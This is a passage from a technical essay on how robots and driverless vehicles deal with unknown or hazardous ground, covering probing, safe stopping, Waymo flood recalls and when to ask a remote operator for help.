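The first test of the method used a simulated drone that learned to fly past a pillar at 0.5 metres per second, using images of only 16 by 16 pixels. With *λ* at 0, the drone came close to the target speed but had fast collisions while learning. Higher values made the collisions slower, but very high values also slowed learning.

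Replacing *λs* with a constant tested whether any extra caution would have had the same effect. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and left it further from its target speed. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but it flew far too slowly. Raising the penalty *c* did not reduce collisions, probably because a larger penalty has little effect when the network wrongly puts the probability of a collision near zero.

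The results on real robots were more mixed. A drone with a target speed of 1.6 metres per second had far fewer collisions with *λ* at 2 than at 0, especially at higher speeds, but its final speed fell short of the target. A pilot took over before each crash, and the software counted each takeover as a collision. A small radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as before. Kahn and colleagues ran the car only twice at each setting, for about 15 minutes each time, so the 13% drop could easily be due to chance.

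They warn that a robot whose uncertainty estimates are too high will be "perpetually scared", while one whose estimates are too low may crash at speed. The estimates are likely to be too low on unfamiliar ground that looks familiar.

### Slowing down where there is little room for error

In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to a full-size off-road vehicle. They found it hard to tune a direct penalty on uncertainty. A fast vehicle's position a few seconds ahead is always somewhat uncertain, but this hardly matters in an open field. Their planner therefore penalises uncertainty only where it could lead to an accident.

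For each step of a possible drive, a neural network predicts the vehicle's position, heading and speed, along with the likely error in each. The planner checks nine states, the predicted one and eight that differ from it, and uses the score of the worst one. In an open field all nine are safe, so the vehicle can drive fast. Between two trees, the vehicle hits a tree in some of them unless it slows down, which shrinks the likely error.

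The vehicle used this method to pass slowly between a tree and a ditch about 1.2 metres deep. Earlier software, which limited speed according to how close and dense the hazards were, had rolled it into the ditch.

The planner also has to avoid rewarding the vehicle for crossing dangerous ground quickly. Many planners add a penalty for every moment the vehicle spends on bad ground, so crossing a dangerous patch at 8 metres per second incurs a quarter of the penalty of crossing it at 2. Gibson and colleagues instead penalize each metre travelled on bad ground, and increase the penalty for hazards in the map as the vehicle's speed increases.

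Most of the serious damage during the project came from hitting ditches too fast. The ditches often appeared only as gaps in the map, so the planner treats unknown space as deadly and requires each 5-second plan to stay entirely out of it. Five seconds is longer than the vehicle needs to stop from top speed, but a plan that holds 10 metres per second for that long needs 50 metres of known ground. Gibson and colleagues make an exception for ground that the cameras recognise as a trail, which lets the vehicle drive close to its limit of 30 mph. Under this exception, the vehicle could still hit an unseen trench across a trail.

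Researchers drove about 2.9 kilometres of trail twice to measure how much time caution adds. In the first run, the eight displaced versions were twice as far from the prediction as in the second. The first run took 303 seconds and the second 272, so the extra margin added about 11% to the time. Neither run included an accident, so they do not show how much safer the extra margin made the driving.

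This planner does not detect unfamiliar ground. It estimates uncertainty from the vehicle's past movements on all kinds of terrain, without camera images, and that uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric. When the vehicle drove onto a muddy field, it slid sideways at up to 5 metres per second because the planner had no advance information about the mud. It hit nothing because the field was open and the planner kept a wide margin once the slide began.

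### When slowing down does not help

Slowing down helps only if the harm depends on speed or the extra time changes what the vehicle does. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy when it hits a wall to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce the height it falls if it drives over a cliff. Near a cliff, slowing down helps only if it lets the robot detect the edge and stop.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected flood water that might be impassable and continued at a reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

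The car detected the flooding but did not respond correctly. Waymo described the same defect, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered the software in 3,791 vehicles that can drive without a person. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's letter to Waymo, warns that entering a flooded road can cause a loss of control. On the day of the incident, before the recall, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive.

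Deep water can carry a car away however slowly it is driven. A 2,200-kilogram car with a footprint of 8.5 square metres floats once the water is about 26 centimetres above its underside, if little water gets in. Its tyres lose grip before that, because the water already supports part of its weight. The sideways push depends on the depth and speed of the current. Driving slowly also gives the current longer to act. Crossing 30 metres of water takes 15 seconds at 2 metres per second and 3 seconds at 10.

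Slowing down is a sensible way to drive through shallow water, because a slower car is less likely to skim over the surface and lose its grip. It is also a sensible first response to water of unknown depth, as long as the car stops if it still cannot tell whether the water is passable. At 20 mph, it should brake no later than about 14 metres from the water.

Looking longer with the same cameras and lidar would often not be enough. The car might need a depth gauge or advice from someone who could see more. Stopping can also cause problems. Barmann reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) that a Waymo stopped in front of flood water in San Francisco that November and blocked one of the few passable lanes.

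Low speed can also create a hazard. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, point out that a slow vehicle may get stuck in a ditch that a faster one could jump. They give each patch of ground a cost that changes with speed:

cost = *A* × *e*^(−(*v* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²)),

where *μ* is the worst speed for that patch, *A* is the cost at that speed and *σ* sets how quickly the cost falls at other speeds. If *A* is 0.8, *μ* is 3 metres per second and *σ* is 1.5, crossing at 3 metres per second costs 0.8. Crawling at 1 costs 0.33, and jumping at 7 costs 0.02.

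Zhao and colleagues drove over the same ground at different speeds and scored each crossing, mostly on the risk of rolling over. They then trained a neural network to predict the three numbers from a lidar height map. In their tests, the system cut detours by 75%. But jumping a ditch safely requires information about the width of the gap and the condition of the ground on the other side. If the vehicle cannot identify that ground, going round may be the only safe choice.

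### Looking from another position

A second look helps if the things that might be there would produce different sensor readings. For a ditch, it can help long before the robot reaches the edge, because the sensor sees deeper into the gap as it gets closer. A sensor half a metre above the ground can see 10 centimetres down into a 1-metre-wide gap from 5 metres away, and 12.5 centimetres down from 4 metres away.

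Suppose the robot can drive through ruts up to 10 centimetres deep. From 4 metres away, it should be able to see the bottom of any such rut. If it can see only the far wall, the gap is too deep and the robot can turn back. The visible strip is about 1.4 degrees high at that distance, so a lidar with beams 0.7 degrees apart should hit it about twice. A robot may have to go much closer to inspect a possible ramp, as the robots that used virtual surfaces did.

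A closer view can repeat the same error. When Gibson and colleagues' vehicle reached a creek, lidar reflections on the water made the creek look like a deep ditch, and the vehicle stopped and reversed. To correct an error like this, a robot needs to use a different kind of sensor or touch the surface.

### Touching glass

In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a drone that taps suspected glass. The 895-gram drone has two flexible 3.3-gram sensors at the front. They bend on contact, which changes their electrical resistance.

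The drone tests a pane in four steps:

1. A neural network outlines possible glass in the camera image. Depth readings from the frame around it show where the pane should be.
2. If the planned path crosses the pane, the drone flies to a point 1 metre in front of it.
3. It flies towards the middle of the pane at 0.2 metres per second. If the sensors bend, the software marks the whole pane as solid and uses the point of contact to correct its position on the map.
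4. If the drone gets 1 metre past the expected position without touching anything, the software removes the pane from the map.

At 0.2 metres per second, the drone has 4% of the kinetic energy it would have at its top speed of 1 metre per second. The test takes about 5 seconds if the glass is there and 10 if it is not, plus the time to turn and get into position.

Chen and colleagues compared the drone with two others in a simulation that contained real panes and openings the camera had mistaken for glass. One of the other drones avoided everything that looked like glass, and the second discovered glass by bumping into it. Each drone made five runs of ten trips.

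| Method | Average time for ten trips | Average distance | Average contacts with glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all suspected glass | 282 s | 288 m | None |
| Bump into glass and map it | 265 s | 249 m | 35.6 |
| Tap suspected glass | 223 s | 160 m | 5.2 |

With tapping, the drone took about 21% less time than when it avoided all suspected glass, mainly because it could use openings that only looked blocked. The time saved depends on how often the camera raises false alarms. In a building where nearly every suspected pane was real, the taps might take more time than they saved.

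The real drone also got through a half-open sliding window, although the camera had marked both halves as glass. The drone touched the right half, found it solid, then tried the left half and flew through. In a room with two fixed windows, it tapped both, found no way past and hovered safely.

The method cannot protect the drone from glass that the camera misses, because the drone taps only surfaces flagged as possible glass. A single touch also confirms only one point. If the camera outlines a pane and an opening next to it as one sheet, touching the glass would also mark the opening as blocked on the map.

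### Feeling the ground while walking

A legged robot touches the ground with every step, so it can correct its map as it walks. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* introduced an influential way of doing this in 2022, for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Its neural network combines a height map with proprioception, such as joint positions and body movement. The combination is

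*b* = *g* + *α* × *e*,

where *g* is an estimate that draws on the robot's recent movements and sensor readings, and *e* contains features of the current height map. The network sets each value of *α* between 0 and 1. Values near 0 shut out the map, so the robot walks mostly by feel. The network learned in simulation when to do this, from maps with deliberate errors.

In one test, a foam block looked solid but gave way under the robot's foot. The network lowered its estimate of the ground height after contact and kept the new estimate after the foot left the block. The sensors did not properly detect a block of clear acrylic, so the robot walked as if the floor were flat. When the robot's foot hit the block, the network raised its estimate and the robot changed its steps.

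The researchers also covered the sensors and sent the robot up and down two stairs. It bumped into the first stair, adjusted and climbed up. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but stayed upright.

Vision still helped when it worked. With the height map, the robot reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 centimetres high and walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground. An earlier controller that used only proprioception started to fail at 20 centimetres and walked at half the speed. The new controller also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without a fall.

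*Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied the same method to a two-legged robot. *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025) used every step of a 12-kilogram robot to measure the properties of sand and an artificial crust, and compared a slow crawl designed for sensing with a faster trot. *TACOS* (2026) uses the robot's movements while a foot is on the ground to judge how unstable the foothold was, including both sinking and slipping. These judgements train a system that chooses footholds from camera images, so a bad step can help the robot avoid similar ground.

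Correcting the map after a step works only if the robot survives the step. A robot that sinks a few centimetres into soft foam has time to recover, but one that steps off a cliff does not. The 2022 paper warns that where the map lacks information at a narrow cliff, the controller treats the ground as continuous, so the robot may step off. The paper suggests that a robot could probe with its foot where the ground is uncertain.

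### Testing a foothold before using it

Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues (2025), in *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain*, gave a four-legged robot a way to test the ground before it commits its weight. The robot needs no special foot sensors, because the software calculates the force on each foot from the joints. For each step, the robot does the following:

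1. It plans the next full stride and calculates the largest and smallest forces the new foothold will have to bear in each direction.
2. It moves its body over the triangle formed by the other three feet, so that it will stay upright if the ground gives way.
3. It puts the fourth foot down and applies each of those forces for a tenth of a second.
4. If the foot moves more than 3 centimetres, the robot lifts it and tries another spot. It has three alternatives, 7.5 centimetres apart.
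5. If the ground holds, it tests four more points 2.5 centimetres around the first, and uses the foothold only if they hold too.

If every spot fails, the foot returns to its last safe position and the robot waits for a new direction.

In an experiment, the robot had to cross a 1-metre platform of planks that tilted under load. The planks looked like a flat, continuous floor on its map, so the robot could not see that they would tilt. With the tests, it crossed the platform in an average of 6.5 minutes over five crossings. Without them, its legs got trapped under the planks. It also crossed loose rocks without using its map.

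At that speed, a robot would need more than an hour to cover 10 metres, so it could not test every step of an ordinary journey. Medeiros and colleagues suggest using camera images to decide where testing is worthwhile. The robot would still be at risk on ground that looks sound but is not, such as the tilting planks.

A more thorough test is also riskier. To push as hard as a real step does, the robot has to lean towards the foot it is testing, so it may fall if the ground collapses. Medeiros and colleagues gave priority to balance, so the test force can be slightly lower than the force of the actual step. The test still found the collapsing planks, but ground that only just passes could still fail later. A six-legged robot has less of this problem because its other five feet support it.

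### When is a test contact safe?

A test contact is safe when the machine can pull back from the worst result. The rest of the machine must be on ground that will hold even if the tested spot fails, and the contact must be too gentle to cause damage. The table applies these conditions to some common hazards.

| Ground | Possible test | Is the test safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected glass | Tap it slowly with a soft sensor | Yes, if the machine is light and slow |
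| Loose planks or rocks | Push with one foot | Yes, if the other feet are on firm ground |
| Mud or deep sand | Push with one foot, or drive one wheel in | Usually for a foot, but a wheel may get stuck |
| Edge of a drop-off | Reach forward with one foot | Only if the edge will not crumble under the other feet |
| Thin ice over deep water | Push with one foot | Not from the ice, which may also break under the other feet |
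| Flooded road | Drive the front wheels in | No, because a hidden hole or strong current could take the car before it reverses |

A robot on the bank could still test deep water or thin ice with a long arm or pole. A car has no such tool, and its wheels put its full weight on whatever it tests.

A safe test is also worth making only if it is reliable enough. Suppose a patch of mud has a 50% chance of trapping the robot for 10 minutes, and a detour adds 3 minutes. Crossing without a test adds 5 minutes on average, so a robot that can't test the mud should take the detour. A 1-minute test that is always right lowers the average delay to 2.5 minutes, because the robot then needs the 3-minute detour only half the time. If the test misses one in ten of the patches that would trap the robot, the average delay is 2.85 minutes, still slightly less than the detour.

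If failure instead meant losing 10,000 minutes, because the patch might hide a shaft, relying on the same test would lose more than 500 minutes on average, almost all of it from missed shafts. To lose less time than the 3-minute detour, the test would have to miss fewer than about 1 shaft in 10,000.

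## When should it stop, and what does stopping cost?

A machine has to stop if it cannot identify the ground ahead, go around it or test it safely. Stopping is a natural default because it requires no knowledge of that ground. But the machine still needs a safe place to stop, and on a public road it may block traffic behind it.

### What counts as a safe stop

When a vehicle cannot or should not continue a trip, it should end up in what is usually called a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At the standard's Level 3 of automation, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which covers today's driverless taxis, the vehicle must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

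Under the standard, the vehicle may stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or drive back to its depot, depending on what has gone wrong. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk the vehicle can reach from where it is, which may still be considerable.

A vehicle may need to stop even when no part has failed, as in a flood. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when the sensors or the planned behaviour are inadequate for the situation. The San Antonio accident fits that description, because the car detected the flood and drove on. The standard's remedies include improving the system, restricting its use and handing control to a person.

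### Choosing where to stop

A car that finds water across the road can stop in its lane. It stays on road that its sensors have checked, but another driver may run into it. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, though it may have to cross ground it has less information about.

The better choice depends partly on how long the car will wait. Let *q* be the chance of an accident while pulling over, *r* the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car in its lane, and *s* the same chance at the roadside. Pulling over is safer if the wait is longer than

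*q*/(*r* − *s*).

Suppose *r* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is 1 in 100,000. If the roadside is visibly dry and *q* is also 1 in 100,000, pulling over is safer for any wait longer than about 7 seconds. If the roadside may be under water and *q* is 1 in 1,000, pulling over is safer only for waits longer than 11 minutes.

In a storm the roadside is often the wettest place, because engineers slope roads so that rain drains to the edge. On a road with two lanes on each side and a typical 2% slope, the kerb is about 14 centimetres lower than the middle. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that during the Atlanta floods of 20 May 2026, a Waymo carrying passenger Rachel Knudsen first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking area.

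Backing out takes the car over ground its own wheels have just crossed, and it leaves the lane clear. But it needs an empty road, and in a lane used by 500 cars an hour, one arrives every 7 seconds on average. Robots working away from traffic can reverse much more often. The underground robots that used virtual surfaces, for example, reversed at cliff edges.

### Machines that cannot simply halt

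A legged robot in mid-step may fall if it freezes. In the simplest model of balance, which treats the robot as a weight on a light leg, the robot comes to rest by placing a foot at a distance of

*v* × √(*h*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed, *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot walking at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass half a metre up needs a foothold about 23 centimetres ahead. If that foothold is the ground it has just failed to identify, the order to stop has come a step too late.

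A four-legged robot can freeze at almost any moment if it walks slowly enough to stay balanced on three feet, as the robot that tested its footholds did. Cutting the power is rarely a safe way to stop, because the legs may collapse.

A drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts. A drone with 20 minutes of charge that is 8 minutes from base can hover for at most 12 minutes before it must turn back. If it hovers longer, it can't reach base and has to land nearby, which requires it to identify safe ground. Chen and colleagues' drone hovered when it found both windows closed, which was sensible but could only be temporary.

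Stopping can make things worse for a car already in water. By the earlier estimate, a 2,200-kilogram car floats when the water is about 26 centimetres above its underside. If the water is 10 centimetres above the underside and rising by 1 centimetre a minute, the car has at most 16 minutes before it floats, and it will lose its grip sooner. Reversing along its own tracks is probably the best way out if the current is weak and the road behind is clear.

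Stopping in fast traffic can cause a crash. A driver approaching at 65 mph on a wet road may need about 150 metres to stop, and may not see a car halted just beyond a bend or in heavy spray in time. The car should slow down early and leave the traffic lanes if it can detect safe ground beside them.

### What a stopped car costs

The argument for stopping by default is that a delay is usually easier to put right than an accident. A stopped car can turn round, wait for help or carry on later, while a car that has driven into deep water may be unable to do any of these. A car that gets stuck partway across also blocks the road, probably for longer than one that stopped at the edge.

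The main argument against stopping is the delay to other people, which grows much faster than the length of the stop. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour are using a partly flooded street that can carry 1,200. If a stopped car blocks one of the remaining lanes and cuts the capacity to 600, a queue grows by 400 cars an hour. Once the lane reopens, the queue shrinks by only 200 an hour.

| Length of stop | Longest queue | Time to clear the queue | Total delay to drivers |
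|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33 cars | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 67 cars | 20 minutes | 17 hours |
| 30 minutes | 200 cars | 1 hour | 150 hours |
| 1 hour | 400 cars | 2 hours | 600 hours |

Doubling the length of the stop quadruples the total delay, because more drivers join the queue and each waits longer. In practice some drivers would take another route, so the delays in the last two rows are probably too high.

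To compare these delays with the loss from a failed crossing, suppose an hour of a driver's time is worth $20 and an empty robotaxi is worth $100,000, or 5,000 hours. If stopping would block the lane for 30 minutes, crossing costs less on average when the chance of losing the car is below 3%. If someone can clear the lane in 10 minutes, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

The argument for stopping is much stronger with a passenger on board. If one in ten such accidents is fatal and a death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the limit for the 30-minute stop falls from 3% to 0.2%. Even an empty car can injure someone if the water carries it away.

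A robotaxi that stops on a flooded street can block other traffic. On 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped at about 10:20 a.m. on Oak Street in San Francisco, where two lanes had flooded and water was spouting from manholes. A witness complained that it was blocking the shallowest lane. Barmann reported that several Waymos had apparently stalled on the street. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

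One passenger said he spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay during a storm. The car pulled over more than ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer reach the company's support line. Each stop may have been reasonable, but together they left him stranded.

At about 10:35 that morning, the fire department rescued two people from cars in flood water elsewhere in the city. Nothing suggests that a Waymo delayed the crews, but emergency vehicles need clear lanes most in this kind of weather. In August 2023, the department said that stopped robotaxis from another company, Cruise, had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise disputed this and said traffic could still pass to the right of its car.

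Many cars in a fleet can also stop at once, because they all respond to a problem in a similar way. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes an outage in Wuhan in April 2026 in which more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped in traffic. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 also left Waymos blocking junctions. Neither incident began with unknown ground, but a storm that floods many streets at once can also stop many cars.

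### Pressure to stop less often

An operator can reduce false stops by making its detector less sensitive. Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week in May 2026. If a detector wrongly stopped 1 trip in 1,000, a fleet of that size would make 500 false stops a week. If the cars also met 10 dangerous floods a week and the detector missed 5% of them, it would miss one every two weeks.

A less sensitive setting might cut the false stops to 50 a week but miss 20% of the floods, or two a week. It would prevent 450 false stops a week but put 1.5 more cars in deep water, so it would be worthwhile only if one such accident did less harm than 300 false stops. The operator would notice the drop in false stops within a day, but the extra accidents might not happen until the next storm.

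It can also be hard to tell which stops were false. Traffic Technology Today reported that a Waymo stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin in early May 2026, and that witnesses said drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty. This suggests the stop was false, but the water may have been shallower in the next lane. If an operator counts every such stop as an error and makes the detector less sensitive, its cars may drive into deeper water.

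The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber had programmed its self-driving test cars to wait one second before emergency braking, partly because false alarms could make them brake hard for no reason. In March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board mainly blamed the safety operator's failure to watch the road, but Uber removed the delay after the crash.

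A rule against blocking traffic can override a correct stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that kept its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions.

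The software update that followed gave priority to staying stopped. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a year later NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. The same conflict could arise at a flooded road. A car might correctly stop at the edge, detect a growing queue behind it and then drive into the water to clear the lane, unless its software gives more weight to the danger of the water than to delaying traffic.

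### Did the Atlanta car stop?

FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* describes how the Atlanta storm completely flooded some ordinary cars and forced the authorities to close part of the Downtown Connector, a major motorway. An empty Waymo was stuck in the water for about an hour.

Waymo said that its car in Atlanta "encountered a flooded road and stopped". TechCrunch's *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods* (2026) cites local news reports that the car drove through the flooded street before getting stuck. ABC News' *Waymo's self-driving car drives into flood waters in Atlanta* (2026) also says the car stalled after driving in.

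These accounts can all be true, because Waymo did not specify in its statement whether the car stopped before reaching the water or in it. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights. The water could have risen around the car after it stopped in time, but that would not fit reports that it was driving through the flood. It seems more likely that the car drove in and then stopped, too late to reach a stable state.

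The Watchers (2026), a website that monitors natural hazards, counted at least two other Waymos that drove into flooded streets that day. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported several stranded cars, including one carrying one of the paper's journalists, but Waymo told the newspaper that only one car needed recovery and "a handful" were temporarily delayed.

Knudsen's account suggests that more than one car had the problem. According to The Washington Times (2026), she said that her car got past one pool of water but hit a second, which was not extremely deep, without slowing as much as she expected. A passenger's impression of speed is weaker evidence than the car's recordings, but what she described resembles the defect Waymo had reported to NHTSA two weeks earlier.

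### Keeping machines away from floods

An operator can avoid some of these decisions by keeping its machines away from places that may flood. J3016 calls a vehicle's operating limits its operational design domain. These limits can cover geography, weather, time of day and types of road, and a regulator may have to approve them. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to California's utilities commission records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved expanded limits for the company on 21 November 2025.

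The simplest limits are permanent, such as removing a low-lying underpass from the map. Others depend on conditions, such as closing a road to the fleet when forecasters expect heavy rain. Both work even if the cars cannot recognise water, but they also keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

As an interim remedy for the flood recall, Waymo limited its cars' driving by place and weather. Its report to NHTSA describes map changes and weather-related controls that excluded more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. All affected cars had these limits by the end of 20 April 2026, the day of the San Antonio accident. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* adds that the company limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

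A month later, the limits failed to keep a Waymo car off a flooded road in Atlanta. Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that the car reached the road before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about flash flooding. Waymo used these alerts to plan its service, but told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that they were only one of several inputs.

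The interim remedy also targeted higher-speed roads, so it may have left slower city streets open. More importantly, the recall report describes changes to where and when the cars could drive, but no change to what a car did when it detected water. So a car that met a flood outside the restricted places and times could still have the original defect.

The Next Web attributes the San Antonio accident to software that had no firm rule to stop for water. That is plausible, but the recall report describes only the behaviour and gives no cause.

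Even a perfect rain forecast would not predict every flooded road. Clogged drains left standing water on some of Atlanta's streets, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a burst main, but the company did not answer.

A fleet also takes time to leave the streets. Suppose trips have up to 20 minutes left when the operator announces a pause, and each car then needs 10 minutes to reach its depot. The last cars leave the roads after 30 minutes. If a street floods within 15 minutes of the first heavy rain, an alert issued when the rain starts comes too late for some of them. Those cars still need to recognise the water and stop before it.

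After the Atlanta flood, Waymo set a much broader limit by pausing its whole service there. It also paused service in Austin, Dallas and Houston because of severe weather, and its San Antonio service had been closed since late April. Semafor counted six cities, but Transport Topics and other reports name these five.

The pause stopped service in five of the 11 US cities where Waymo had been operating. Its 500,000 weekly trips average about 6,500 a day in each city, though those five may well have had fewer. Each cancelled trip inconveniences someone, and some passengers would have used a human driver on the same wet roads. The pause therefore reduced the risk to Waymo's cars more than the risk to the public.

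Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that the pause was the right response in the short term. He said a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world has to. Atlanta's service resumed within days. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called this premature in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) and argued that companies should first show that their cars are safe in bad weather.

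### Fewer cars in the November storm

By November, Waymo was also reducing its fleet before storms. Waymo said it had tracked the San Francisco storm for hours and scaled back service before stopping it completely (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). It paused all service at about 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the car had stopped on Oak Street.

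A smaller fleet should have fewer stranded cars, but each car is no better at handling water. If 1 car in 100 gets stuck, cutting the fleet from 1,000 to 500 reduces the expected number of stuck cars from 10 to 5, but any of those 5 can still block a busy street.

Waymo stopped its whole service before the next storm. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that the company agreed to this because of heavy rain and king tides, the highest tides of the year. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no end date.

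Pausing early means the operator doesn't have to clear cars from the streets during a flood, but it does more harm than a later pause if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a pause is as bad as stranding 20 cars, and a flood would strand 50. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 40%. If the cars handled water well enough that only 5 got stuck, pausing wouldn't be worthwhile even if a flood were certain. The operator could therefore set looser limits if the cars behaved better at the water's edge.

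### The missing final remedy

Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy for the flood recall by the end of November 2026. In its May report, the company said only that a remedy was in development. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo that the description of the remedy was missing and that it had to submit an amended report. Later that month, Waymo said it was working on further software updates for flooded roads.

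On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) still described Waymo's response to the flood recall as a restriction on where the cars could go. This is a journalist's summary, so it does not rule out software changes. The cars in San Francisco did stop or pull over at many flooded streets, perhaps because Waymo had improved their response to water. But the original defect concerned faster roads, and the cars may always have stopped more readily on city streets.

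A final remedy would need to make the cars stop before water that may be impassable, even on faster roads and without a weather alert. To avoid more incidents like the one on Oak Street, it would also need to help them turn round or find somewhere to wait without blocking the road.

Waymo's experience with freeway construction zones suggests that even a completed remedy may not be enough. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June, every driverless Waymo car had new software that recognised construction zones better, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in one.

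Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide while it worked on another remedy.

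## When should it ask a person?

A stopped machine still has to decide where to go next. A person looking through its cameras may be able to make that decision in seconds, even from another country. But asking takes that person's time and delays anyone waiting for the answer, so a machine should ask only when the loss it expects to avoid outweighs these drawbacks.

### When an answer is worth the wait

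Let *p* again be the probability that a crossing fails, *L* the loss if it fails and *D* the loss from taking a detour. Let *C* be the price of a question, including the person's time and the delay. If the person is always right, the machine takes the detour only when the ground really is dangerous, and its average loss is

*C* + *p* × *D*.

A robot or vehicle that doesn't ask for help loses *p* × *L* on average by crossing or *D* by going round. If it asks, it loses *C* + *p* × *D* on average, so it should ask when that is less than both *p* × *L* and *D*.

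Suppose a robotaxi finds dark water across a street. A detour adds 6 minutes, asking a person takes 1 minute, and losing the car counts as a delay of 10,000 minutes. If there is a 5% chance that the water is too deep, the average delay is 500 minutes for crossing, 6 for the detour and 1.3 for asking (1 minute for the question, plus a 5% chance of the 6-minute detour).

People also misjudge water. If the person wrongly clears a share *m* of the dangerous crossings, the average loss from asking rises to

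*C* + *p* × (1 − *m*) × *D* + *p* × *m* × *L*.

The table shows when asking is the best choice for this car.

| Dangerous crossings the person wrongly clears | Asking is best when the chance of danger is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% and 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.01% and 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% and 4.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% and 0.5% |

The car may as well cross if the risk is below 0.01%, and it should take the detour without asking if the risk is above the upper limit. A person who wrongly clears 1 dangerous crossing in 100 is too unreliable for the car that faces a 5% risk, because it would lose 6.3 minutes on average by asking, compared with 6 minutes by taking the detour. Wrongly forbidding a safe crossing does much less harm, since the car loses only the 6 minutes.

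Asking a person helps more when the car has no easy way round. If the only alternative is to wait an hour for the water to go down, asking the same person reduces the average loss from 60 minutes to 9.

### A safe place to wait

The vehicle also needs somewhere to wait for the answer. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi company, replied that its cars usually ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. If the person cannot solve the problem, the car stays in a minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

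In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wrote that he did not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait for help. He argued that a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition meets the standard for Level 4 automation. If it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably only Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

### What a person can tell from a picture

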